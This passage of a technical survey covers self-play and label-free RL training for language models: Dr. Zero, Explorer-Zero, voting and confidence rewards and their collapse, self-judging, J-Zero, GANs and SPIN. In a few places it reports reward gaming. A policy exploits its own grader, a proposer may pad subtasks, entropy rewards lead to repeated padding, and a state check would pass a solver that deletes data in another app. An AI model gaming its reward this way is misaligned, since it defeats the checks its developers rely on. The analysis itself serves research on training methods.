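| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| Search-R1-7B (already trained to search) | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B finished within a point of each other, so a large part of the base model's 26-point gain probably came from learning the basics of using the search tool and giving an answer. The starting answers come from public question-answering datasets, although the paper's title describes the training as unsupervised.

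*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) removed that dependence. Its proposer starts from Wikipedia passages and writes both question and answer, with instructions to support each step from the text. Each question takes one to four lookups, or hops. A separate solver, trained from the same starting model, attempts each question n times. If it succeeds k times, the proposer earns (n − k)/(n − 1), or nothing when k is 0 or n. The proposer also earns a bonus for correct format. Yue and colleagues admit that this reduces wrong and ambiguous answer keys without eliminating them.

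The method also trains the proposer with less compute. In standard GRPO, the proposer would write 4 questions from each prompt and the solver would attempt each one 4 times, for 20 rollouts in all. Here the proposer writes one question and the solver attempts it 5 times, for 6 rollouts, and the baseline comes from other questions with the same number of hops. Each rollout may involve several searches, so the reduction is considerable.

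The results came close to those of Search-R1, which trains on human-written questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Dr. Zero averaged 32.6 percent and Search-R1 32.7, and with 7 billion the scores were 37.2 and 38.4. The smaller model did better than Search-R1 on all three sets of single-hop questions and worse on all four multi-hop sets. (These scores require an exact match with the reference answer. They look much lower than those of Lu and colleagues, who used a language model as judge.)

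Progress stopped early:

| Round | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 31.9 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 32.6 | 36.0 |

Both solvers peaked within about 50 steps, and rounds beyond the third brought little or no improvement. The 7-billion-parameter model's headline score is from the second round, the best of the three. That model was also less stable, most often because token IDs didn't match from one search step to the next, which is a software fault that changing the reward can't fix.

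### Answers from the state of an environment

Some tasks, such as putting an apple in a fridge or splitting a bill in an app, produce a change in the environment rather than a written answer. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) turns such changes into answer keys. It uses three simulators: ALFWorld (a household described in text), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and AppWorld (a set of everyday apps).

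1. The proposer explores the environment and declares a task.
2. It carries out the task itself, marking subtasks along the way. The software saves the state of the environment at each one and at the end.
3. The environment goes back to its starting state, and the solver gets only the task description.
4. If the solver's final state matches the saved one, it earns 1. Otherwise, it earns the share of subtasks whose saved states it reached.

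The task must be possible because the proposer has already done it. This is an advantage over inventing tasks from a description of the environment, which scored 4.8 percent on ScienceWorld. Letting the proposer act first raised the score to 24.7 percent, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9 percent. Adding subtasks changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the second gain doesn't show which change mattered more.

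Partial credit helps most when every rollout fails. Suppose a task has four subtasks, and 2 of 8 failed rollouts complete two of them while the other 6 complete one. The rewards are 0.5 and 0.25, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the 2 had fully succeeded and the other 6 had earned nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight advantages would be zero. On AppWorld, about 22 percent of rollouts received no reward when subtasks were used, compared with 39 percent without them.

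Here are the success rates alongside two other self-play methods. In Self-Challenging, a fixed proposer writes tasks and the code to check them, and R-Zero takes the most common final state among the solver's rollouts as correct:

| Training | ALFWorld (4B) | ScienceWorld (4B) | AppWorld (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
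| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Training on human-written tasks still gave better results than self-play alone, and self-play followed by human-written tasks gave the best results. But the combined run trained for 200 extra steps, which may explain some of its lead.

Matching states can reject correct solutions and accept harmful ones. A solver that satisfies a vague description differently from the proposer ends in a different state and fails. On AppWorld, the check covers only apps that the task mentions and the proposer changed, so a solver that did the task and also deleted something in another app would pass. Liu and colleagues point out that their check measures whether the agent completed the task, not whether it acted safely.

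The proposer also earns a bonus for every subtask it declares, which could lead it to pad its tasks. The average number of subtasks rose from 0.8 to 2.3, but by tracing actions, Liu and colleagues found that a larger share contributed to the final result with subtasks than without. A filter also removes subtasks that repeat one another.

Explorer-Zero is the only one of these loops whose proposer is paid most for a task that the solver gets right half the time. Leaving out the various bonuses, the formulas give the following rewards for 8 attempts:

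| Correct out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Dr. Zero | Search Self-play | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Search Self-play can reward the proposer for unsolved questions because a check has already confirmed that the documents contain the answer. Without such a check, the rule in the top row would reward the proposer for broken tasks.

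### Answers from an optimization program

Companies use mathematical optimization to plan deliveries, staff rotas and investments. Programs such as Gurobi find the best solution once the problem is written as variables, constraints and a quantity to maximize or minimize. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn descriptions in words into this form. The proposer writes a problem in words together with its mathematical form and code, and Gurobi computes the best achievable value. The solver sees only the words and must write a formulation and code that reach the same value.

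The proposer's reward is zero for a problem that Gurobi can't solve. Otherwise, it depends on whether the proposer's own code is right and on the problem's structure, such as how many constraints share variables, but not on how often the solver succeeds. A filter then removes problems that the solver always or never gets right. In a separate test, this structural reward worked better than one based on solve rates.

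After 15 rounds of self-play with 64 training problems each, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 81.6 percent on six benchmarks. The ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 59.9, and StepORLM, a specialist model trained on about 50,000 annotated problems, scored 83.9. The gap with StepORLM was wider on complex linear programs, where the self-play model scored 58.6 percent and StepORLM 77.5.

The check compares only the final value, and during training it allows an error of 1 percent. A formulation that leaves out a constraint can pass if that constraint doesn't change the best solution. Like Lean, Gurobi can't check whether the problem's text matches the mathematics. If the proposer omits a constraint from the text, the gate removes the problem only if all the solver's attempts fail.

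### Whether to train the proposer

Three of these loops also ran with a proposer that got no training of its own:

| Loop | Both roles trained | Solver only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner (7B) | 46.8 | 45.4 | 1.4 |
| Search Self-play (7B) | 49.5 | 44.2 | 5.3 |
| Solver-grounded optimization (8B) | 81.6 | 75.1 | 6.5 |

In Search Self-play, the solver soon mastered the questions a fixed proposer could generate. Its training reward rose to nearly 0.9, and its scores on two held-out benchmarks then began to fall. When both roles trained, the reward dipped slightly after its initial rise because the questions got harder.

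In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the proposer and solver share weights, so the proposer changes as the solver learns, even without a reward of its own. Removing the earlier tasks shown to the proposer lowered the score by 3 points, more than leaving the proposer untrained did. The optimization loop also shares weights, but its score fell much more without proposer training. Its proposer has to write formulations and working code, which are skills the benchmarks test, so training the proposer also gives the solver direct practice.

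An untrained proposer is a sensible starting point for such a loop because it can't learn to exploit a reward. The proposer has probably reached its limit when the solver's training reward approaches 0.9 and the held-out score has stopped rising.

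## Training without an outside check: votes, confidence and self-judging

When no interpreter, answer key or document can check the output, a training loop can use intrinsic rewards, such as agreement among rollouts or the model's confidence in each token. These rewards measure consistency or confidence instead of correctness, so training on them helps only while consistent or confident answers are also more likely to be correct.

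### Votes and confidence as rewards

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards agreement. The model writes several solutions to a question, a program extracts the final answers, and every solution with the most common answer earns a reward of 1. Suppose that, out of eight solutions, five reach 12, two reach 7 and one reaches 30. GRPO then gives each solution that reached 12 an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29. If the right answer is 7, this update makes the model less likely to produce it.

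He and colleagues collect the main variants:

| Reward | What a rollout earns | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its answer is the most common | TTRL, R-Zero |
| Vote across rephrasings | The same, with a second vote on a reworded question | Co-Reward |
| Semantic agreement | The share of rollouts whose answers mean the same | EMPO |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of its next-token distributions from uniform | Intuitor |
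| Token entropy | Minus the average entropy of those distributions | EM-RL, RENT |
| Trajectory entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens it wrote | EM-RL |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of those tokens | RLSC |

The distance in self-certainty is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's own. With a vocabulary of four tokens, it is 0 when all four are equally likely, 0.43 when one has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 when one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Confidence rewards don't require answers that a program can extract and compare, so they apply to more kinds of text than votes do.

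R-Zero uses the vote to reward its proposer as well. If s is the share of the solver's rollouts that gave the majority answer, the proposer earns

1 − 2·|s − 1/2|

minus a penalty that grows with the share of similarly worded questions in the batch. Before the penalty, a question on which 4 of 8 rollouts agree earns 1, one with 6 earns 0.5, and one with all 8 earns nothing.

An even split in the votes gives GRPO the strongest training signal but is weak evidence that the majority answer is right. The proposer can earn the same reward for a hard question as for an ambiguous one with no right answer. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, running the code in Python would show which answer is right.

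### Why voting sharpens what the model already prefers

He and colleagues start from the usual objective with a KL penalty, where β is the penalty's strength and π_ref is the reference policy. For a fixed reward r, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In majority voting, r is 1 for rollouts that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others. Going all the way to the best policy therefore multiplies the majority answer's probability p by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything:

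p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40, and the right one has 0.35:

| Full updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
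| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the two answers had traded places at the start, the same three updates would have raised accuracy from 40 to 93 percent.

The sharpening theorem extends this to a whole run. If the majority answer never changes and every update makes progress, p converges to 1. The model then always gives the initial majority answer, though its reasoning may still vary.

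The theorem gives the speed as geometric, with the gap 1 − p shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update, or 0.37 when β is 1. According to the proof in the appendix, this rate holds only for full updates, and it is exact only in the limit. In the table, the gap shrinks by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. Real training takes partial steps. If an update covers a fraction η of the distance to the best policy, the factor near p = 1 is about

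1 − η·(1 − e^(−1/β))

With η at 0.1, each update closes about 6 percent of the remaining gap instead of 63 percent. The proof also requires η to stay above some fixed minimum. The main text assumes only that p keeps rising, so p could still level off below 1.

The derivation uses the current policy as the reference for each new update. If the reference stayed at the starting model, p would settle at its value after one full update (0.64 in the example), but this would limit the damage only when β is large. He and colleagues tried a β of 0.005, for which e^(1/β) is e^200 and the best policy gives the majority answer practically every time. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They blame competing pressures from the reward and the penalty, but going by the formula, a simpler reason may be that the penalty was far too weak to stop the sharpening. Their default runs had no KL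 penalty, in which case the speed of sharpening depends only on η.

One experiment tested whether the majority answer stays the same during training, using four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The leading answer never changed. Its share of the votes rose from between 7 and 15 percent at the first step to at least 98.5 percent by step 50, so an answer can take over even if it starts with far less than half the votes.

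With the usual 8 rollouts, the vote is much noisier. In the example above, the right answer would get more votes than the wrong one about 36 percent of the time, even though it is less probable. Chance can therefore decide the vote early in training if the two answers are about equally probable, but is unlikely to if one is much more probable than the other.

### Early gains, then decline

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems, using true answers in one run and majority votes in another. At first, the model trained on votes matched or beat the one trained on true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another American mathematics contest. Later its accuracy fell while its voting reward kept rising.

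They then varied the settings one at a time:

| Setting | Result with majority voting |
|---|---|
| 32 rollouts per question | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts per question | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 4 or 8 rollouts per question | Stable for one pass through the data, about 270 steps |
| 64 updates per batch instead of 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Unstable accuracy of the voted answers |
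| Sampling temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, but lower peak scores |

More rollouts make each vote more reliable, but they sped up the collapse, which He and colleagues attribute to a stronger push towards the majority answer. Reusing a batch for many updates hurts because the votes come from an older version of the policy. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

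The five rewards they compared failed in three ways:

- Gradual decline. Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data.
- Short outputs. Under the probability reward, responses became too brief.
- Repetition. Under both entropy rewards, the model padded its responses with repeated text.

Arithmetic explains the last two. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 0.12. A response of 200 tokens at 0.98 each has a total of only 0.018, although each token is more probable. Multiplying probabilities therefore favors short responses. Averaging log-probabilities over the tokens removes this bias but favors repetition. If a 200-token response has an average log-probability of −0.5 and the model adds 800 tokens of repeated text, which is so predictable that each token scores −0.01, the average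 rises to −0.11 without any change in the answer.

How soon training collapses also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80 percent throughout. He et al. call collapse inevitable, but this result shows that a good starting model can delay it beyond the length of an ordinary training run. Larger models weren't more stable. Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and the 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter one.

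### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He et al. turn these differences into a test for choosing a base model. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which voting rewards agree with the true rewards less than 1 percent of the time. By then, nearly every rollout gives the same wrong answer. Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary RLVR. The step predicted these gains at least as well as the gap between a model's success rates with 256 attempts and with one.

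To make the test quicker, they used one question per update, which speeds up collapse. The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, or 662 steps in total. They estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion to train all seven models with true answers.

The test needs some true answers, although they say it needs none. The training doesn't use any, but they define the collapse step by comparing voting rewards with true ones, so someone has to supply answers for at least a sample of the questions. The correlation is also based on only seven models, so the test is better suited to ruling out weak candidates than to ranking similar ones.

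### Why small sets are safer

In another experiment, the team kept training fixed at 600 steps, with 32 questions per step, and varied the number of distinct questions. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 distinct questions, but with 512 or more, the voting reward rose while accuracy fell. The results for 32 and 512 questions each held across three random seeds.

This is probably because the model can memorize answers to a few questions without changing much else. A model trained for 600 steps on 32 questions had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the starting model, about half that of the run with 512 questions. On a large set, the model can't raise agreement question by question, so training changes its general behaviour.

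In runs on single problems, the answers themselves improved little. He et al. trained a model on 25 MATH-500 problems, with a separate run for each, using the trajectory entropy reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong.

Training on wrong answers can still improve a model's answers to other questions. In one run, nearly all of the 32 training questions had a wrong majority answer from the start, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. The model can't have gained from the answers themselves, so it presumably learned something more general, such as finishing with a usable answer. In a related test, training on any one of six problems, with mostly wrong rewards, corrected the model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on.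 This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was already close to solving those two problems, the same two whose answers had improved when it trained on them directly.

TTRL's usual setting, training on the test questions without their answers, fits within these limits. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the run stayed stable and also improved AIME 2024 scores. Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for 100 passes produced larger gains:

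| Model | Vote over 1,024 answers, untrained | Single answer after TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 68.1 |

The theorem assumes that majority answers stay fixed during training. If they had, a trained model could at best have matched its initial vote. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 points above its initial vote, so the right answer must have replaced a wrong majority on about five problems. Training on some questions seems to have changed the votes on others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved with random rewards, so the result needs repeating with models from other families.

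Training on a small set of questions protects the model's general ability, but not its answers to those questions. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, training usually ends with all rollouts giving that answer. Anyone who uses agreement between rollouts to decide which answers to trust should measure it before this kind of training.

### Whether a data gate prevents the decline

The gate experiments seem to contradict these results, since a solver with a self-consistency reward trained stably as long as a strict gate removed invalid tasks. The two sets of runs differ in several ways:

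| | Gated self-play | Voting on DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Tasks | Self-made Python programs, predict the output | Human-written contest mathematics |
| Longest run | 700 steps | About 1,000 steps |
| Solver rollouts | About 90,000 | About 500,000 |
| Outcome | Stable | Collapse |

(The rollout count for DAPO assumes the default of 8 rollouts for each of 64 questions.)

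The gated runs may have ended too early to show a collapse. They used less than a fifth as many rollouts as the most stable voting run had used when it collapsed. A gate clearly helps within that time. But training on the DAPO problems collapsed, and a gate that checks validity would have let practically all of them through, because they are valid questions with definite answers. A gate removes tasks on which agreement is meaningless, but it can't stop the solver from agreeing on a wrong answer to a valid question.

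The tasks may also explain part of the difference. Predicting a short program's output means following definite steps, so agreement may be a better sign of correctness there than in contest mathematics. The gated loop also kept making new tasks, at least early on, instead of reusing a fixed set. Running the gated loop for 500,000 rollouts would help separate these explanations.

### R-Zero with and without human examples

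*J-Zero* reports that R-Zero's performance peaks after two iterations and then declines. Each iteration trains the proposer and then the solver. At the peak, R-Zero's average score across mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following was 4.7 points above the base model for Qwen3-4B-Base and 4.3 points above it for Qwen3-8B-Base.

R-Few keeps R-Zero's proposer reward but gives both roles some human-written examples. The solver skips questions that are too easy or too hard, and the human examples get extra weight. Yu, Liang and colleagues drew these examples from WebInstruct, a large dataset gathered from the web, and compared the result with General-Reasoner, which trains on all of it:

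| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The first 2,300 examples gave about two thirds of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero at 4 billion parameters and about half at 8 billion. R-Few's apparent win over General-Reasoner at 8 billion depends on one benchmark, AMC. Without it, R-Few averages 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. This is still a good result, since R-Few used a twentieth as much human data as General-Reasoner.

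A small set of easy problems with answers can also make votes safer to use. In EasyRL, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, combined 2,000 easy labelled mathematics problems with 18,000 harder ones without answers:

1. Train the model on the labelled problems with ordinary RLVR.
2. Have it answer each unlabelled problem twice. If the answers match, accept the shared answer as a label.
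3. Where they differ, ask the model to reflect on its candidate answers, and accept the result only if the entropy of those answers is low. Leave the other problems for later.
4. Train on the accepted problems together with the labelled ones.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model and the remaining problems.

(Anyone who implements this should check the entropy limit. Its default is 0.3, but two different answers have an entropy of 0.69, so the filter would reject every such case unless it used more samples or a looser limit.)

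The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 38.5 | 21.4 |
| RLVR on the 2,000 labelled problems | 35.7 | 43.3 | 23.6 |
| EasyRL, round 1 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 24.4 |
| EasyRL, round 2 | 38.6 | 46.6 | 23.9 |
| EasyRL, round 3 | 40.3 | 50.6 | 24.9 |

RLVR with true answers for all 20,000 problems brought the two Qwen models to 39.5 and 49.5, slightly below EasyRL. But two of the five benchmarks are very small, and each model had only one attempt per problem. Over 90 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain in the third round came from six more correct answers on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Llama's scores barely changed between rounds.

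The filter improved results more than any other part of the method. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the filtered labels with ordinary label-free training after the first step, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell by 3.9 points and the smaller model's by 5.3. EasyRL should undergo consensus collapse more slowly than TTRL, because it leaves out questions the model is unsure about and keeps true answers in every round. Three rounds are too few to tell whether it prevents collapse or only delays it.

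### Models that judge their own work

A model can also grade its own rollouts directly. This works best when checking is much easier than solving. In Countdown, a number puzzle, a player might have to make 36 from 3, 5 and 7. Finding (5 + 7) × 3 takes some search, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such puzzles, with each model grading its own solutions. Both scored much higher than with an entropy reward. The grades became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the grader. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 percent while the true solve rate kept rising.

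The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two grading prompts tested, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60 percent to more than 80. Because self-verification relies on a procedure for checking, He and colleagues count it as an external reward. However, the model carries out that procedure itself and can get it wrong, whereas a short program could check Countdown solutions without error.

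### Self-play for open-ended text

Essays, advice and stories have no such procedure, and three recent training loops handle them in different ways. *Language Self-Play* uses a fixed judge to score the solver's responses. *G-Zero* has no judge. Its proposer writes hints, the loop uses them to build pairs of better and worse responses, and the solver trains on those pairs. *J-Zero* trains the judge along with the proposer and solver.

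The judge's standards in *J-Zero* come mostly from outside the loop. It starts as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model trained on preference data that people helped to curate. The "zero data" in the title therefore leaves out a large human contribution. One iteration goes like this:

1. The proposer trains for 5 steps. It earns more for tasks on which the solver's responses score badly, with penalties for repetition and bad format.
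2. From a new batch of tasks, the loop keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most.
3. The solver trains on these tasks for 15 steps, with the judge's score as its reward.
4. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of responses, learning to score the better one higher.

The loop ranks the two responses in each pair by how they were produced, so the judge never labels its own training data. In one kind of pair, the solver's response ranks above the proposer's because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other, the solver answers a task in parts, the proposer combines the partial answers, and the combined response ranks above the solver's single-step response.

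The checkable tasks in this table cover mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The open-ended ones come from AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and a creative writing benchmark:

| Training | 4B, checkable | 4B, open-ended | 8B, checkable | 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | 53.1 | 15.3 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 15.5 |
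| *J-Zero*, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | – | – |
| *J-Zero* | 54.4 | 20.8 | 58.6 | 23.4 |

The existing reward model accounts for most of the improvement. With the judge frozen, the 4-billion-parameter model achieved 82 percent of the full method's gain on checkable tasks and 60 percent on open-ended ones. R-Zero and G-Zero had no such judge, so comparing them with *J-Zero* is weak evidence of the value of training the judge. The frozen-judge run is the fairer comparison. It improved about as fast as the full method for three iterations and then levelled off, while the full method improved through all ten.

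Ten iterations are 150 solver steps, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 that the most stable voting run lasted. The scores also come from each method's best checkpoint, chosen by performance on the benchmarks themselves, which a team without a labelled test set couldn't do.

The open-ended scores also need some caution, because language models grade all three benchmarks and may share the judge's preferences. Progress was uneven too, with the 4-billion-parameter model rising from 6.2 to 28.6 on AlpacaEval but only from 2.5 to 4.8 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts.

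The rules for labelling pairs were less reliable than they sound. *J-Zero* had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in each pair. Claude preferred the solver's response to the proposer's 87.9 percent of the time at first and about 66 percent later, as the tasks got harder. It preferred responses assembled from parts only 21.1 percent of the time in the first iteration. That rate stayed below half until the fourth iteration and later reached 70 to 80 percent. In the first three iterations, most of the pairs with assembled responses therefore trained the judge to prefer the response Claude considered worse.

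Even so, leaving these pairs out lowered the overall average by 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for leaving out the solver-proposer pairs. One could add the assembled responses only from the fourth iteration, once Claude prefers them more often than not, but *J-Zero* doesn't test this.

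## GAN-style loops: a learned opponent as verifier

When no program can check an output, good examples can still serve as the standard. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns by trying to fool a discriminator trained on such examples. Several recent language-model loops also train a generator against a learned opponent but use no real examples, so the theory behind GANs doesn't apply to them.

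### The original game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train a generator G against a discriminator D. The generator turns random noise z into a sample G(z). D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample x is real. The two play for the value

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real samples and the second over noise. The discriminator tries to maximize V and the generator to minimize it. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

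D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of x among real and generated samples. Suppose there are only three possible outputs:

| Output | Share of real samples | Share of generated samples | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |

If D* is above one half for an output, the generator should produce that output more often. V is −1.20 here. If the generator matched the real shares, D* would be one half everywhere and V would be −log 4, or −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, against the best discriminator, only a perfect match brings V that low. V then equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the real and generated distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

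In the ideal case, the game ends when the generated data matches the real data, so the real data is the standard of correctness. The generator gains nothing by improving on the real examples. If 5 percent of them contain a mistake, the ideal generator makes that mistake 5 percent of the time.

The proof assumes that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover real training, which adjusts network weights instead.

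### Why training can go in circles

Ordinary training moves downhill on one loss, but in a game each player's step can undo the other's. Take the game in which one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. If both follow their gradients at once with steps of 0.1, then

new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x

When you square and add these, the cross terms cancel and leave 1.01(x² + y²), so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01, about 1.005, at every step. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and are 1.64 times as far from it after 100 steps. With smaller steps, the distance grows more slowly but still grows.

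Other update rules behave differently. These start from x = 1 and y = 0:

| Update rule | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both at once, steps of 0.1 | 1.64 |
| Both at once, steps of 0.01 for x and 0.1 for y | 1.05 |
| Taking turns, steps of 0.1 | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both at once, steps of 0.1, with y²/2 subtracted from y's payoff | Under 0.01 |

The second row is a two-speed update, in which the discriminator learns faster than the generator. It only slows the spiral in this game, but it can help more in a GAN, because the discriminator has a definite best response to each generator and can stay close to it by learning quickly. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator steps per generator step, although they used one in their experiments. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, still thought that one discriminator step per generator step worked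 best in practice.

The last row is a simple gradient penalty. If the discriminator scores a sample x as y times x, then y is the slope of its score, and the penalty keeps that slope small. With this penalty, the players' parameters spiral inwards.

### Vanishing gradients

The discriminator usually gets ahead early in training, when generated samples are easy to spot. Suppose it gives a generated sample a probability D = 0.01 of being real. The gradient of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before conversion to a probability) then has a size of only 0.01, so the generator hardly learns. Goodfellow and colleagues have the generator maximize log D instead, which raises the gradient to 0.99 without changing the equilibrium.

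The Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance as the measure of difference between real and generated data. Suppose every real sample is the number 0 and every generated one is θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 whether θ is 0.1 or 100, so it doesn't show which way to move θ. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, is |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the generator improves. To estimate it, a critic scores every sample and maximizes the gap between the average real and generated scores, with a limit on how steeply the score may change.

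The first version enforced that limit by clipping the critic's weights. According to the 2017 overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gulrajani and colleagues made training more stable by penalizing the size of the gradient instead. Their penalty pulls the gradient's size towards 1 rather than 0, so it wouldn't make the xy game converge.

In his tutorial, Goodfellow argues against the common practice of trying to keep the generator and discriminator evenly matched, because the discriminator estimates the ratio of real to generated data correctly only when it is optimal. On this view, a strong discriminator is harmless as long as the generator's loss still has a usable gradient.

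### Mode collapse

A generator trained against a frozen discriminator gains nothing by varying its output. In the three-output example, its best response is to produce C every time, because the discriminator rates C highest. The discriminator then learns that C is usually fake and lowers C's rating to 0.17, so the generator switches to A or B. The same cycling occurs in rock-paper-scissors. The tutorial describes a test in which the real data formed several clusters and the generator produced one cluster at a time, cycling among them.

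Total collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common, for example when many generated pictures show the same dog. The tutorial attributes the problem to the order in which the two networks are optimized. A generator optimized against the discriminator's best response has to cover all the data, while one optimized against the current discriminator can put all its output on one point. Training both networks with simultaneous gradient steps often has the second result.

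Minibatch features address mode collapse by letting the discriminator compare a sample with others from the same batch, so it can detect near-duplicates. Unrolled GANs address it by training the generator against how the discriminator would respond over its next few updates. Unrolling ten or fewer updates noticeably reduced mode collapse on small tasks, although fully optimizing the discriminator would take tens of thousands. The tutorial found mode collapse under several losses, so a better loss alone may not restore variety.

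Text poses a further difficulty, because the discriminator's gradient cannot pass back through the generator's choice of discrete tokens. One solution is to treat the discriminator's score as a reward and train the generator with a policy-gradient method, as most adversarial loops for language models now do.

### SPIN: the previous model as opponent

SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) avoids the problem by using the language model's own probabilities as the discriminator. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already learned to imitate a set of responses:

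1. Take 50,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data, each with its reference response y.
2. Have the current model write its own response y′ to each prompt.
3. Train a new model to favour y over y′.
4. Use the new model as the next opponent and return to step 2.

The loss for one pair is

L = log(1 + e^(−g)), with g = λ·[log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) − log(p_new(y′)/p_old(y′))]

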